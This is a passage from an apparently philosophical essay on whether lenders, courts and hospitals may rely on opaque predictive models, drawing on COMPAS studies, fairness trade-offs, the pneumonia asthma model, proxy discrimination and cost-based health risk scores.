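Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the volunteers' pooled answers were right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual volunteers averaged 62%. A formula that used only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid repeated the experiment with 400 new volunteers and included each defendant's race, accuracy was 66.5%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

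The study drew several replies. COMPAS's owner, equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are not predictors in the risk model, and that the study lacked an independent validation sample. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of them from the Administrative Office of the US Courts, disputed the study's premise, method and conclusions. In *Can non-experts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2019) questioned whether the volunteers had matched the statistical methods.

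Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got similar results. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and the researchers' own simple statistical model 68%. They then changed the conditions, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 people across four sets of defendants. In the three new sets, people did worse than the algorithms. In the set where 11% of defendants were rearrested for violent crimes, people were right 83% of the time if they learned the answer after each prediction and 60% if they didn't. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment, which provided it, probably made people look more accurate than they would be in practice.

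More information also helped the algorithms more than it helped people. In one set of descriptions, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each defendant, on topics such as work and drug use. The half of the defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, little better than chance. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R, an established risk score, included 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own model included 80%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results.

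The later work weakens the claim that COMPAS is no better than an untrained reader, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is accurate enough to keep someone in prison. In the original 1,000 cases, 48% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 52% of the time. COMPAS improves on that by 13 percentage points but is still wrong about nearly 350 people. COMPAS also dates from 1998, so we can't infer from these figures how well a current model could do.

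COMPAS's errors also differ by race. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score. Dressel and Farid found a similar pattern in predictions made by volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports false-alarm rates near 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants, for both the volunteers and COMPAS.

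Defenders of COMPAS answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often. Both findings can be true. Suppose a score has two levels, and in every group 60% of the people marked high reoffend and 20% of those marked low do. If 75 people in a group of 100 are marked high, 50 of the group reoffend. Of the 50 who don't, 30 were marked high, a false-alarm rate of 60%. If only 25 people in another group of 100 are marked high, 30 of the group reoffend. Of the 70 who don't, 10 were marked high, a false-alarm rate of 14%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) attributes the gaps that ProPublica found to this kind of difference in reoffending rates. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible.

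The more relevant of the two standards for the evidential duty is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Unequal false alarms may still be unfair, but reducing them involves choosing who should bear the harm from mistakes, and that choice is part of the decision rule.

### Why a good average does not vouch for one person

COMPAS and the pooled volunteers were about equally accurate, yet they disagreed about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. One of them was wrong in each of those cases, and a judge can't tell which from their average accuracy. Credit scores raise the same problem. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different American credit bureaus. Even if all the bureaus had respectable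 accuracy figures, whether a consumer got a mortgage could depend on which bureau the lender consulted.

A well-calibrated model can still miss evidence that would change a lender's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 14% chance of default, but a lender that looked at their bank statements could tell that 50 of them have a 4% chance and the other 50 a 24% chance. About 14 of the 100 would default (2 from the first group and 12 from the second), so the model passes the calibration test. But if the lender relies on the model and refuses anyone with a risk above 10%, it refuses all 100, including the 50 lower-risk applicants to whom it should have lent.

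A model's estimates can be badly wrong for a whole class of people even when the model passes its accuracy tests, as happened in a medical project in the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks, which are opaque, were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight.

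The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that was keeping asthma patients alive.

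A test on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error. Those hospitals had treated their asthma patients in the same way, so the asthma rule would have appeared accurate. Researchers also could not ethically withhold care to see what happened. The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they used logistic regression instead because they could not tell what else in the networks might need fixing.

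Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the rest. The model adds up one curve for each of 46 features and a term for each of ten pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect have the same cause. A doctor can correct such a curve by hand or delete it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not learned it.

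Whether the asthma estimate counts as accurate depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, while a doctor needs to know how they would fare without it.

Some people object to statistical evidence about individuals even when the statistics are sound. In a well-known kind of example from the philosophy of law, 1,000 people attend a concert but only 100 of them have paid. The organiser sues an audience member chosen at random. There is a 90% chance that he didn't pay, yet most people think a court should not find against him on that basis, even though it might accept a witness who is right 90% of the time. One explanation is that the witness would probably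 have said something different if the man had paid, whereas the headcount would have been the same.

This worry has less force in lending. The lender isn't accusing an applicant of anything, and a forecast of whether she will repay has to generalise from other people because she hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. Loan officers generalise too. Still, Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, identify several ways in which algorithmic sentencing and teacher evaluation fail to treat individuals with respect. A modest version of the demand seems reasonable: a decision-maker may use statistics about similar people, but it should also use any better evidence it has about the individual.

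### Evidence that the decision-maker had and ignored

The duty not to ignore available evidence plausibly covers what the lender already holds, what the applicant sends in, and whatever else the lender could easily get, but it can't cover everything anyone could find out. How much the model's opacity interferes with this duty depends on whether the evidence corrects one of the model's inputs.

If an applicant proves that her missed payment was her bank's mistake, the lender can correct the record and run the model again without understanding how the model works. But suppose she sends a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the model has no field for future income. An officer with the short list of rules can see that it leaves out income growth, and can adjust for the new job. An officer with an opaque estimate can't tell whether the model has already picked up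 her prospects from her profession or recent spending, and so might count the new job twice or not at all.

In the asthma case, too, the model did not account for relevant evidence, namely that asthma patients went to intensive care. Doctors at those hospitals knew this, but somebody had to read the rule to see that it mattered.

A decision-maker can look for signs that a model has neglected evidence, even without seeing how the model works. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists some of these signs. If two markedly different people get the same decision, the model may have missed a salient feature. If two apparently identical people get different decisions, it may have used an unrelated feature or chosen at random. Sometimes a single output is so odd that a flaw is the most reasonable explanation. The lender could search its files for such cases, but it would first have to decide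 which differences between applicants ought to matter.

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a lender can safely ignore a fact about an applicant. The two-feature formula that matched COMPAS suggests that dozens of further facts may add almost nothing to overall accuracy. A fact that matters to only one applicant in 1,000 can change overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it may be decisive for her. The lender owes the duty to her, so pointing out that the other 999 estimates would have been the same doesn't discharge it.

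### How a postcode can stand in for a group

Inadmissible evidence is the hardest of the three to detect, because a model can use it without having it as an input. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In group A 12% default, and in group B 8%. Postcode X has 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and within each group the default rate is the same in every postcode. The lender doesn't record anyone's group and estimates risk from postcode alone.

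| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in postcode X | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Expected defaults in X | 48 | 8 | 56 (11.2%) |
| Applicants elsewhere | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Expected defaults elsewhere | 12 | 32 | 44 (8.8%) |
| Share refused with a 10% cut-off | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The lender refuses everyone in X and approves everyone else, so it refuses four-fifths of group A and one-fifth of group B. It refuses 352 of the 440 members of group A who would have repaid. The 100 members of group B who live in X also have a complaint, because the lender estimates their risk of default at 11.2%, although people like them default 8% of the time.

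In this example, postcode helps predict default only because it indicates who probably belongs to group A. The same refusals could have a different cause. Suppose a factory in X has closed, and people there default at 11.2% whichever group they belong to, while everyone elsewhere defaults at 8.8%. The lender again refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B, but now the postcode reflects a local fact that affects both groups alike. One could still object to the result, but it would be odd to say that the lender had used group membership as evidence.

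The lender can't distinguish these two cases from refusal rates alone. It would have to compare repayment inside and outside X within each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. A lender that avoids recording race in order to be fair may therefore be unable to find out whether its model uses a proxy for race.

Deleting the postcode might not help, because an opaque model may infer the same information from the shops where an applicant uses her card. Older methods can have the same problem. Pedreschi and colleagues recount that in the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified from surnames and places of birth. More data may not solve the problem either. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the more widespread an injustice is, the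 more likely a model is to pick it up from the data, and says that some inputs to COMPAS serve as proxies for race.

Outsiders can struggle to establish even which inputs a model uses. The COMPAS questions include whether a defendant's parents have ever been to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Equivant says that most of the questions don't affect the risk score, so a defendant who answers that his father went to jail can't tell from the questionnaire whether that answer counted against him.

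### Why evidence that predicts well may still be inadmissible

The forbidden evidence in the postcode example is valuable to the lender. As before, suppose the lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. It would expect to earn nothing by lending to all 1,000 applicants, 6,000 by lending only to those outside X, and 10,000 if it knew each applicant's group and lent only to group B. So someone who thinks this evidence is inadmissible can't argue that it is bad evidence.

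One reason to exclude predictive evidence is that the pattern behind it may come from an injustice. If members of group A default more often because employers underpay them, a lender that rejects them because of that pattern adds a second disadvantage. This reason is persuasive, but it may exclude too much, because low income can have the same origin and hardly anyone thinks a lender must ignore income. Another reason is that people should not suffer for things outside their control, such as a father's prison record. But age is also outside our control, and it was one of the two features in the formula that matched COMPAS. Perhaps evidence should be excluded only when several such reasons apply. A defendant didn't choose his father's conviction, it concerns someone else's conduct, and it may reflect unjust policing, so the case for excluding it is stronger than the case for excluding his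 age.

Philosophers also disagree about whether morality can restrict belief at all. On the two orthodox views Osborne describes in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, we owe each other either nothing as believers or only responsibility in forming beliefs. Rima Basu rejects both views, arguing that morality makes demands on belief that go beyond the evidence. *Moral Encroachment And Doxastic Wronging* supports this claim by noting that evidence alone often doesn't settle what someone should believe, because the answer also depends on what she wants to know or do. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, holds that we ought morally to believe only what our evidence suggests. That would forbid the lender to believe that group A defaults at 8%, but it wouldn't oblige the lender to form a belief about each applicant's group.

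The lender may not need to settle this. When a judge tells jurors to disregard an illegally obtained confession, they may still believe it, but they must not base their verdict on it. Similarly, a lender could know that group A defaults at 12% and not use that fact in its decisions. The duty would then seem more practical than evidential, although Grant and colleagues class it as evidential. On either view, the lender has to know whether its model used the evidence.

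### Whether audits find more than reading the model does

A critic can accept all three duties but deny that they count against black boxes, because statistical audits may find these faults better than reading the model. Several philosophers would sympathise. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Babic and colleagues argue that explanations of a model's mechanism are neither necessary nor desirable for ethical decisions, and that decision-makers should instead justify the decisions and their outcomes. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that openness about how an algorithm works is not the best way to serve procedural fairness, trust, contestability and planning.

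The postcode example supports the critic. A readable rule that adds 3 points for living in X looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who lives there, but a table of refusals by group shows the disparity. ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS errors without seeing the formula. An auditor could also have found the asthma fault in an opaque network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watching the estimated risk fall.

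But someone would have had to think of asthma first. The 1990s team learned about it only because one of their models was readable, and they missed chest pain because that model happened not to include it. The later model had 56 terms, and only those terms could affect a patient's estimate, so a doctor could review them all. A neural network with the same 46 features may respond to any combination of them. There are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible triples, and an auditor who has tested every pair still can't be sure how the network responds to the triples.

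Reading a model can also reveal faults in the data that accuracy tests miss. Caruana and colleagues noticed that their model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero. The test patients' records followed the same practice, so the model's accuracy on them did not reveal the error.

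This advantage is smaller for large models. The same researchers built a second model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Some faults escape both an audit of a model's outputs and a reading of its formula. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) argues that social context can undermine any analysis that looks only at a system's outputs, and that much work on fair algorithms overlooks problems in the underlying data. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests will still look accurate in an audit and have a formula that looks reasonable.

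So the critic is right about differences between groups, and about accuracy wherever the lender can observe outcomes. The objection is weaker where nobody suspects the fault, where past treatment has distorted the outcomes, or where the neglected fact concerns one person. A lender can also audit an interpretable model, so choosing one doesn't rule out the critic's method. It didn't reduce accuracy in the pneumonia study either, where the interpretable model had an AUC of 0.857 and the best opaque model in the comparison had 0.849.

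Both methods depend on access. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a lawsuit over MiDAS, the software Michigan used to decide unemployment benefit cases. The plaintiffs asked for its decision trees, including every customisation and the reasons for each change. Decision trees are among the easier models to read, but the private contractors resisted disclosure, arguing that their decision trees were trade secrets.

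## Checking the content of the decision rule

Even if a parole board knew for certain that a prisoner would shoplift within two years of his release, it would still have to decide whether that justifies keeping him in prison for two more years. Babic and colleagues discuss two medical models that raise the same issue, both loosely based on real systems. One estimates when a patient will die. Even if the estimate is perfect, a doctor has to decide whether to tell the patient. The other allocates donated organs. A hospital could know exactly how long each candidate would live with and without a new kidney, and still not know whether to give it to the person who would gain the most years or the one who has waited longest.

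Decision-makers therefore need an acceptable decision rule as well as sound evidence, and Grant and colleagues count this among their practical duties.

### The argument from acceptable rules

An acceptable rule includes the relevant reasons, gives them defensible weights, excludes forbidden ones and allows for exceptions. A lender's rule would leave out a relevant reason if it ignored income, and its weights would be hard to defend if one late payment outweighed ten years of on-time payments. Race is the standard example of a forbidden reason, whether it enters directly or through a proxy. A decent lender would also make an exception for someone who missed a payment because she was in a coma.

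One way to reconstruct the argument from these constraints to the explainability thesis is:

1. Decision-makers owe each decision-subject a decision rule with acceptable content.
2. A decision-maker that relies on a model's decisions applies the model's rule.
3. Decision-makers often cannot know the rule inside a black box.
4. Whoever cannot know a rule cannot know that its content is acceptable.
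5. In serious matters, decision-makers have a pro tanto duty not to apply a rule to people without knowing that its content is acceptable.
6. So decision-makers often have a pro tanto duty not to rely on black boxes.

Lotteries can be consistent with premise 1, although they look like counterexamples because they take no account of anything about the patient. Babic and colleagues think that handing out scarce vaccines at random could be justifiable in an emergency. Whoever chose the lottery presumably had reasons, such as having too little time to compare people's claims. If those reasons are good, the rule "in an emergency, draw lots" has acceptable content. Babic and colleagues think it would normally be wrong to choose kidney recipients this way. The requirement that a rule have acceptable content explains why, since a hospital has time to find out who needs the kidney most.

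A deeper objection is that people are owed a justified decision, whatever rule produced it. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They compare reviewing an automated decision to hearing an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether those reasons moved her. On this view, a lender could justify refusing a loan with good reasons of its own, even if nobody knows how the model reached that decision.

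Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives an example that supports the opposite view. Someone makes a chess move because it leaves the board looking more balanced, and it happens to be the best move. The move is justified, but nobody should take this player's advice on the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might flag a man as a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he might actually be dangerous. Robbins's examples seem more relevant to a lender than the appeal court example, because a lender applies its model to thousands of people and needs some assurance about its decision on the next applicant. An appeal also begins with reasons that the trial judge has given and stands behind, whereas a lender that makes up its reasons after seeing the model's output is more like a clerk who writes the judgment for her.

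Premise 2 is true when software issues the refusals, but only partly true when the model produces an estimate and the lender applies its own cut-off, because the lender then knows at least that part of the rule.

Premise 4 is too strong. People can know that a secret recipe is safe because an inspector has read it, or because thousands of customers have eaten the dish without falling ill. No inspector can read a model that is opaque because of its complexity, so the lender would have to rely on the model's record of decisions. Whether that record can substitute for knowledge of the rule is partly a statistical question.

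Premise 5 might also seem too demanding. Babic and colleagues argue that trust doesn't require understanding, since doctors prescribe paracetamol although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. But doctors prescribe it because they know that the patient is in pain and that the drug has worked safely for decades. How it works in the body isn't their reason for prescribing it. A lender could similarly say that it uses an opaque estimate because the model has forecast well. It couldn't give that reason if the model also determines how much a refusal matters to the applicant, because a record of good forecasts isn't evidence of that.

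### Where the lender's 10% comes from

The cut-off is the simplest part of a rule to examine. If a repaid loan gains the lender *G*, a default loses it *L*, and *p* is the chance of default, the lender can expect to make

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

on the loan. This is more than zero when *p* × (*G* + *L*) is less than *G*, so the lender should approve when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The lender's gain of 100 and loss of 900 give its familiar cut-off of 10%.

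This calculation counts only the lender's money. A borrower who repays also benefits from the loan, for example by buying a van that lets her take on more work. If this benefit is worth 100, a repaid loan is worth 200 in total, and the cut-off rises to 200/1,100, or about 18%. An applicant with a 14% chance of default now gets the loan, because its expected value is 0.86 × 200 − 0.14 × 900 = 46, although the lender still expects to lose 40.

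Defaults hurt borrowers too. If the lender also counts the damage to a defaulter's finances, the cut-off falls again.

| What the lender counts | Value if repaid | Loss on default | Cut-off | Applicant at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | Refused |
| Also a benefit of 100 to a sound borrower | 200 | 900 | 18.2% | Approved |
| Also a harm of 300 to a defaulter | 200 | 1,200 | 14.3% | Approved |
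| The same, but with the harm at 400 | 200 | 1,300 | 13.3% | Refused |

The applicant's chance of default is 14% in every row, so the lender can't choose between the rows by forecasting better. It has to decide whose interests count and how much. A bank might fairly say that it isn't a charity and that its shareholders are entitled to have it use the first row. That may be right, but it is a moral claim about what a bank owes its applicants, and someone at the bank ought to be able to defend it.

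A lender that could predict defaults perfectly would not need a cut-off, because every applicant's chance of default would be either 0 or 1 and all four rows would give the same decisions. The lender would still face the moral question of whether repayment is the only thing that matters. A public lender set up to help flood victims might reasonably make some loans it knew it would never recover.

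### How a model can hide the choice

A lender that applies its own cut-off to a model's estimate can change that cut-off quickly. If it instead trains a model to output "approve" or "refuse", the training fixes how gains are weighed against losses, possibly without anyone having thought about it.

This can happen when developers train a model only to be right as often as possible about who will repay. This training treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Setting *L* equal to *G* in the formula gives a cut-off of 50%, so a model that learned its task perfectly would approve an applicant with a 40% chance of default. Given its real gains and losses, the lender would expect to lose 300 on her. A lender would soon notice mistakes this expensive, but it would be less likely to notice a model that refuses too many people, because it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

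Training a model on past decisions hides the choice more thoroughly. Any cut-off *c* implies that a default is (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad as a repaid loan is good, so a cut-off of 10% implies that it is 9 times as bad. Suppose the lender's officers used to approve nurses with risks up to 13% and bar staff with risks up to 8%. They were treating a nurse's default as about 6.7 times as bad as a repaid loan is good, and a bar worker's as 11.5 times as bad. None of them wrote this down, and they may not have known it. A model that imitates them will repeat the pattern, but the lender will see only approvals and refusals.

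Models that seem to need no explanation can also contain moral choices like this. Robbins argues that nobody should require an explanation from a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not, since doctors also find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. That seems right about the individual classification. But if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the clinic should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2%. The clinic needs to know whether the program uses a cut-off close to that, even if it can't know what in the photograph led to the classification.

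### A health-care program that ranked patients by cost

The choice of what to predict is also part of the decision rule. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which run programs that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

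According to HealthExec, their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, about 71% with commercial insurance and 29% in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared the algorithm's risk score for each patient in each year with how ill the patient was. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and had at least one more chronic illness, HealthExec reports.

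The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the Black patients got lower scores. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* lists several explanations the researchers suggested. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients use medical services less even when insured, partly because of distance and lack of time. Bias among doctors can also lead to worse care and less trust. Inverse reports that the developers deliberately left race out of the algorithm.

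Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no hospital had yet tried it. In an interview quoted in Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*, Obermeyer said the bias could be fixed "just by changing the thing that the algorithm is supposed to predict", without new data or a fancier neural network. According to *Science*'s summary of the study, a version that no longer used cost as a stand-in for need eliminated the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care.

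*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical center and may not apply elsewhere. A check by the manufacturer makes it less likely that the bias was limited to that center. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients.

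The case also shows that a decision rule can be bad even when its forecast is accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. Two patients might have the same illnesses, but one attends every appointment and costs 12,000 a year, while the other works shifts, lives two hours from the clinic and misses half of his appointments, so he costs 6,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the first patient well ahead of the second, so predicting cost more accurately would only produce this wrong ranking more reliably.

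Adding more inputs can do the same kind of damage. Distance to the clinic would probably improve a forecast of cost, because it helps identify people who miss appointments, but it would push the second patient further down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the hospital case again to study how the choice of risk factors and target affects which patients a program picks.

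Defenders of the explainability thesis often cite cases like this one, but it only partly supports their view. It is strong evidence for premise 1, because patients lost care through a rule that ranked them by the wrong thing. But it doesn't show that anyone needed to understand the model's internal workings. The developer could know the target without understanding any of the parameters, and a short, readable formula for predicting cost would have had the same fault. Researchers can also compare targets using a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased target.

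The hospitals were in a different position from the developer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that doctors using the tool may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of undertreatment. If so, they were applying a rule whose content they didn't understand, and the vendor could have told them what they needed to know in a sentence or two.

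### Robbins's catch

So far the argument assumes that a decision-maker can tell an acceptable rule from an unacceptable one. Robbins argues that anyone who can do this does not need machine learning.

Robbins argues that people demand explanations from AI in order to keep meaningful human control, which means being able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. For that, they need to know which considerations contributed to the particular decision, not just how the algorithm works in general. The explanation should go to the person who uses the algorithm. If a loan is refused because the applicant's debts were too high for her income, a loan officer can tell whether they were high enough to justify the refusal, but the applicant usually can't.

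The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it were acceptable.
2. To check this, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program.
4. So for any decision that requires an explanation, machine learning is unnecessary.

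Robbins calls this a catch-22. Suppose a lender spends millions on an explainable model, and the model rejects an applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The loan officer recognises that these are terrible reasons and rejects the decision. The model then approves another applicant for having low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. The officer accepts this decision only because she already knew that these factors were relevant. The lender could therefore have written a rule based on them without spending millions on the model.

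Robbins thinks explanations can't justify anything when people don't know which considerations are acceptable. A program that paints modernist pictures might output an explanation for every brushstroke, but there is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to overrule one.

Robbins allows that explanations can teach people something. If a diagnostic program relied on a very specific eye colour, doctors wouldn't know whether to accept that. They could test whether the colour is associated with the disease, and if it is, they would have learned something new. But they could then add eye colour to an ordinary program and stop using the machine-learned one for diagnosis.

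Robbins's conclusion is compatible with the explainability thesis, and for some decisions it goes further. Robbins thinks that refusing a loan requires an explanation, so lenders should not leave the decision to machine learning, though they may automate it with rules that people have written. This is stricter than the default in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which allows exceptions when an opaque system clearly improves matters. Robbins's argument is most damaging to those who hope to satisfy the thesis by building learned models that someone can check.

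### Why a learned rule may still be useful

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know all the acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to admit students only on their college grades and their scores on the law school admission test, but not know which weighting picks out the most talented. The weighting can change who is admitted. Suppose one candidate has 90 out of 100 for grades and 60 for the test, while another has 70 and 85. If the two measures count equally, the second candidate scores higher, by 77.5 to 75. If grades count for 60%, the first scores higher, by 78 to 76.

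This reply refutes step 3 of Robbins's argument, at least if "considerations" excludes weights. But it does little to support using black boxes, because even if a computer learned the best weights from the results of past students, the finished rule would be two numbers that anyone could read. The school would also have to decide what "talented" means before the computer could learn anything, because weights that predict first-year marks might differ from weights that predict who becomes a good lawyer.

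Step 2 is also doubtful, because judging a consideration is easier than thinking of it. A maths teacher can see that a pupil's proof is valid even if she couldn't have produced it. Similarly, a loan officer might never think to list "income that varies a lot from month to month" as a reason for caution, but still recognise it as fair when she saw it.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a real model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. None of these is relevant to strokes. They indicate heavy use of health care, so the model may perform differently for people who seldom see a doctor. Nobody would have thought to forbid the use of sinusitis in advance, but a doctor who read the list of predictors could have seen the problem using only general medical knowledge.

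Robbins could answer that the doctors should now remove sinusitis and write the corrected rule into an ordinary program. They probably should. But at this point the two sides hardly disagree. Both would use a readable rule that a computer proposed and people corrected, and machine learning would have done some of the work. (The correction may take more than one attempt. If the developers delete sinusitis and retrain the model, it may put more weight on something else that frequent patients have in common, such as the number of blood tests.)

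Decision-makers can also know part of what a rule should contain. A lender may not know everything that predicts default, but it can insist that a missed payment never makes an applicant look safer, and that no single purchase decides a case. A vast number of rules satisfy these constraints, and machine learning can search among them for one that predicts well.

This reply to Robbins supports the use of opaque models more than any of the others. Developers can build some constraints into a model's structure. For example, they can ensure that its estimate of risk never falls when the number of missed payments rises and the other inputs stay the same. The lender would then know something important about the rule without understanding all of it. Other constraints are much harder to guarantee in this way. Developers can't require a model to give every reason a defensible weight, or to make all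 the right exceptions, without first specifying those weights and exceptions. To check whether a model meets these constraints, someone has to examine the rule itself or infer it from what the model does.

### Inferring the rule from its decisions

A new employee often learns what her manager will and won't approve by watching the manager's decisions for a few months, even if the manager never explains them. A lender might hope to learn a model's rule in the same way, from thousands of its decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who holds that access to the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct the bias without making the model explainable.

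Outcomes can be revealing. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue in which 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come before 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. They find this order hard to justify, but consider the possibility that a coin flip decided it. A random order would put all the white patients first only about once in 10^29 tries, so anyone who saw the queue could rule out a fair lottery without knowing anything about the software.

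Less extreme patterns can have more than one explanation, as the refusals by postcode did. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest patients during a flu outbreak and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital's tests may be worse at detecting illness in Black patients, in which case its rule isn't doing what it was meant to do. Totals can also hide a change of rule. If the hospital notices the imbalance and starts treating the poorest patients instead, the figures for the whole season may look balanced even though the hospital didn't apply a consistent policy.

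Rare cases are harder still. Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair and transparent algorithm for allocating organs, which cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand an algorithm perfectly and still have no reason to trust it. It also shows how little an auditor might learn from outcomes about a fault she could find in seconds by reading the rule. Suppose one patient in 500 drives such a car, and the rule reduces his chance of a kidney from 50% to 45%. Among 10,000 patients, about 20 would be such drivers. The auditor would expect 9 of them to get a kidney, compared with 10 under a fair rule, but chance alone would often move that number by 2 or more in either direction. To have a reasonable prospect of noticing the difference, she would need about 400 of these drivers, and so about 200,000 patients, along with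 a record of what cars they drove.

Exceptions are also hard to check from a sample of past decisions. If one loan applicant in 1,000 missed a payment because she was in hospital, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 decisions contains nobody like her. The lender would need about 3,000 decisions to be 95% sure of including at least one. If the model refused that applicant, her case alone wouldn't show whether it lacked an exception for illness or refused her for some other reason.

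Instead of waiting for rare cases, the lender could submit two invented applications that differ in only one respect and compare the results. This works well for faults that somebody already suspects. If the application has no field for a stay in hospital, the test can't show how the model would treat one, but the lender at least knows that the model makes no exception for it.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* gives a less serious example of an unsuspected fault. Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. Once people had seen this happen, they could easily guess that the moon's shape and colour were responsible. The paper argues that many mistakes will be subtler, and that developers would find it much easier to correct a system if they could easily work out why it goes wrong in unusual cases. Uncertainty about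 the rule also makes it harder to challenge. An applicant might propose a different boundary between approval and refusal, but nobody can say how her proposal differs from the present boundary without knowing where that boundary lies.

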